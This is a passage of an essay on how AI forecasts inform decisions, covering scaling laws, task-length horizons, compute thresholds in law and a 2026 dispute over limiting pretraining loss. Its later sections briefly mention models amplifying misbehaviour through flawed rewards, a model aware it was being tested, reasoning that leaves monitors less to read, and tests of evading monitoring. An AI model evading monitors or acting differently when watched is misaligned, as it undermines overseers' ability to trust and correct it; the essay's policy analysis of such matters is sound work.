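Further down the table, forecasts are generally coarser, feedback is slower and mistakes do more damage. A small improvement in a forecast of electricity demand can therefore be more useful than a large improvement in an assessor, but the planner will find it much harder to tell whether the forecast has improved.

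A training run is an exception to the pattern, since the developer forecasts the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet but still learns the result within months. Developers can also practise forecasting on small models first. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) forecast benchmark scores directly from the training budget. They found that the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law on several popular tests, as long as the ratio of training text to model size stayed the same. Such a law can help a developer decide how much to spend on a run, but not what that ratio should be.

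### Do only fine-grained forecasts help engineers now?

The table gives some support to the view that fine-grained forecasts are immediately useful in engineering, while field-level forecasts help with slower decisions. Rejecting bad requests or routing easy ones to a cheap model can save money the same day. The assessor in the earlier example added 0.25 per request, which comes to 2,500 a day at 10,000 requests a day. The operator can also grade a sample of answers, find where the assessor is wrong and retrain it within a week.

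But engineers also have to make choices that depend on models nobody has released. Suppose a company starts building a coding assistant in December 2026 and plans to launch it nine months later. Customers will accept it if it completes 80% of their jobs. The company has to decide whether to write software that splits each job into small pieces. That work would be wasted if the models available in September 2027 can do the whole job without it.

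Public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours at 50% success. If their success falls with task length as GPT-5's did, their horizon at 80% success is about 5 hours. By the launch, the 80% horizon would reach 28 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months, or 12 hours if it doubles every 7 months, the older rate.

| Typical length of a customer's job | If horizons double every 7 months | If horizons double every 3.6 months |
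|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | Don't write the splitting software | Don't write it |
| 20 hours | Write it | Don't write it |
| 40 hours | Write it | Write it |

A company whose customers have jobs that take 8 or 40 hours doesn't need to know which trend is right. But if the jobs take 20 hours, what its programmers should do this month depends on the growth rate of the whole field. The company would still be wise to test current models on its own jobs first, because progress on them may be slower than on METR's tasks.

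Developers have to look further ahead when buying computing power, because they order chips and electricity years before they know how many customers they will have. Suppose demand in 2029 is equally likely to be 100, 200, 300 or 400 units, each idle unit costs 1, and each missing unit costs 3 in lost business. A developer that buys the average, 250, will lose 200 on average. Buying 300 cuts the expected loss to 150. The general rule is to buy enough to have a 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, chance of meeting all demand. A developer therefore needs to know how likely high demand is, because it would buy too little if it relied on a single best guess for 2029.

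Forecasts about single tasks get the fastest feedback, which makes them easier to improve. But a forecast is useful as soon as somebody acts on it, so a forecast about the whole field can be useful years before anyone can check it.

### Forecasts without a decision

Coarse forecasts often fail to help because nobody has linked them to a choice. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) compares them with the forecasts a person might want before founding a start-up. That person could look at how often start-ups succeed, how their friends' companies did and how likely each step of their own plan is to work. They could then compare their expected income from the start-up with what they would earn by staying in their job.

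A Metaculus tournament on AI progress began with questions about how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030, what share of the US economy software would make up, and how much performance the best graphics processors would offer per dollar. Sempere, a forecaster, thinks such questions add to general understanding of AI but have little connection to any decision someone is about to make. He suggests asking instead whether a particular safety research programme will succeed, or whether a funder will renew a grant. He admits that these may be worse forecasting questions, presumably because it is harder to agree on the answer.

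The criticism is fair, but whether a forecast is detached from decisions depends on who reads it. The price of graphics processors matters a great deal to a company about to order thousands of them. Even a public forecast that no single reader would have paid for can be worth producing if it slightly improves many people's decisions. The AGI dates of 2050 and 2047 are harder to defend on these grounds. An education ministry would need to know which kinds of work will change and how soon, and it can learn little about either from a single date for almost all non-physical work.

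Linking forecasts to decisions makes them harder to score. If a forecast of a high risk persuades people to prevent the event, the forecast will look wrong. Sempere notes that one could ask for the probability if nobody takes any measures, but then nobody can check the answer once someone does. Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. If a pandemic has a 2% chance each year, a forecaster who always says 0% will score better in most years than one who says 2%, although only the 2% forecast would justify stockpiling masks.

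### When present abilities are a poor guide

Someone can identify the right decision and still start from the wrong evidence. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ege Erdil argues that extrapolation works for tasks AI already does at some minimal level, but not for tasks it can't do yet, which he expects to produce most of the future economic gains. As an example, he reproduces computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 table of important AI abilities, which omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics.

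Erdil mainly disputes an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In the calculation, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and automation would be worth the cost for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Costs on those tasks fall by about 15%, a productivity gain of 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure.

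Researchers estimated the first two numbers for AI as it was at the time. If AI could affect 60% of tasks and automation were worthwhile for 80% of those, the same formula would give 8.4%. Acemoglu's estimate may be reasonable for language models slightly better than those of 2024. An energy company that used the estimate to plan a power station for the 2030s would be assuming that AI won't learn to do new kinds of work.

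Erdil prefers to start from how hard a task is in principle, using the human brain as proof that a solution exists. He thinks we already have enough computing power and data for most tasks but lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that finding one will take a total of between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵ operations, with every tenfold step equally likely. The lower figure is the most that people could have used so far. If total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, that covers three of the 15 steps, a chance of 20%. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then adds that the true chance should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

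This is a much weaker basis for a number than a trend line. The upper limit of 10⁴⁵ comes from a physical bound on how much useful computation evolution could have done, and lowering it to 10⁴⁰ would raise the 20% to 30%. No one has a record of how well such estimates perform. But the argument against relying on current abilities doesn't depend on these figures, and the 2016 table supports it well. A planner can reasonably extend a trend when making a choice about the next year or two. For schools and power stations, it is safer to include some scenarios in which AI does work that it can't do at all today, and to prefer plans that are cheap to revise. Being able to change course reduces the need for an accurate forecast, as with the refund in the first example.

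### Thresholds that go out of date

Lawmakers make a forecast when they write a computing threshold into a law about AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ training operations as the threshold for a frontier model, whose developer can face extra safety duties. This threshold is about 170 times the computing used to train Chinchilla. It works only if the most capable models keep needing at least 10²⁶ operations to train.

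Thresholds based on training compute may not keep identifying the most capable models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and often far less. These included models that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had reduced the computing needed for a given ability. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵, but further progress in algorithms could make that number obsolete too, and a less efficient developer could exceed it with a weaker model.

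Sempere points out that the total number of operations can change by up to a factor of two, depending on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two.

Another approach ties developers' duties to what a model can do. Developers name a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, and promise to add safeguards if tests find it. These rules depend on accurate tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one test in which novices try to carry out a simulation of the main steps of an attack with and without the model's help. The funder Open Philanthropy notes that people with different views on the speed of AI progress can agree to such rules, since no added safeguards are required until a model has the dangerous ability.

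Tests for dangerous abilities don't remove the need for forecasts. If a safeguard takes six months to build and the tests reveal the dangerous ability only when training ends, the developer has to choose between holding the model back for six months and using it without the safeguard. A forecast made before training could have let the developer start work on the safeguard earlier.

### The dispute over a yardstick for limits

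In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about what to measure if developers agree to limit their own progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which OpenAI also reports as log-perplexity. Developers would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

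OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin adds that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

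Loss has advantages for this purpose. It summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as most benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. A limit on loss could therefore stop a model earlier than a test of the finished system could.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but argues that it would make a poor limit on its own. His first objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports the figures he uses for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, AECI.

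| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. The evidence is strong because it includes OpenAI's own loss figures and the differences in capability are large. It is compatible with the earlier finding that loss predicts results after a *fixed* amount of reinforcement learning, since developers could increase that amount.

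Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. For example, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or train the model partly for something other than predicting the next token. Customers wouldn't mind, because they don't pay for a low loss. But to lower a score on real tasks, developers would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

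*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some of the actual text a probability of zero. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they would have more trouble with a developer that had a plausible technical reason for changing its training method.

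The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. If a developer makes a mistake in how it rewards a model, intensive training can amplify the resulting bad behaviour. As evidence, he compares four recent Claude models with similar later training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). This evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly concedes, because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested. More pretraining also carries a risk, because OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without written reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

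Larsen and colleagues accept many of these criticisms but would still welcome a limit on loss. An incomplete limit could slow progress somewhat, and developers could add to it later. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force. If a developer then broke the agreement, or somebody stole the algorithms, capabilities could catch up very quickly.

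Estimating how soon a limit would matter also requires a forecast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has a loss of 0.761. OpenAI would release a model with a loss of 0.70 in about April 2027 at the faster rate, but not until the second half of 2029 at the slower rate. The acceleration might be partly an artefact of the test, since OpenAI measured loss on a small set of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions this concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but doubts that it explains the curve.

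Predicting what a model with a loss of 0.70 could do is harder. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reports that groundbreaking mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76 and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. But Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Comparing losses between companies is also hard because they use different test texts. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, but this doesn't mean it predicts text better than Astra.

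Kaplan's alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the company would test unreleased models, and developers would wait some days before using a new model for capabilities research, to leave time for these tests. This seems better than relying on loss alone, because each measure covers a stage of development that the others miss. But it would be harder to turn into a clear rule, since developers would have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict.

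A limit doesn't have to use a measure of capability. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that a company uses for capabilities research. Independent auditors would check the company's accounts and wouldn't have to predict what any model can do. Larsen and Dean estimate that a limit of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. But that estimate is a forecast for the whole field, and a government or company choosing between these limits has no past case to check it against.
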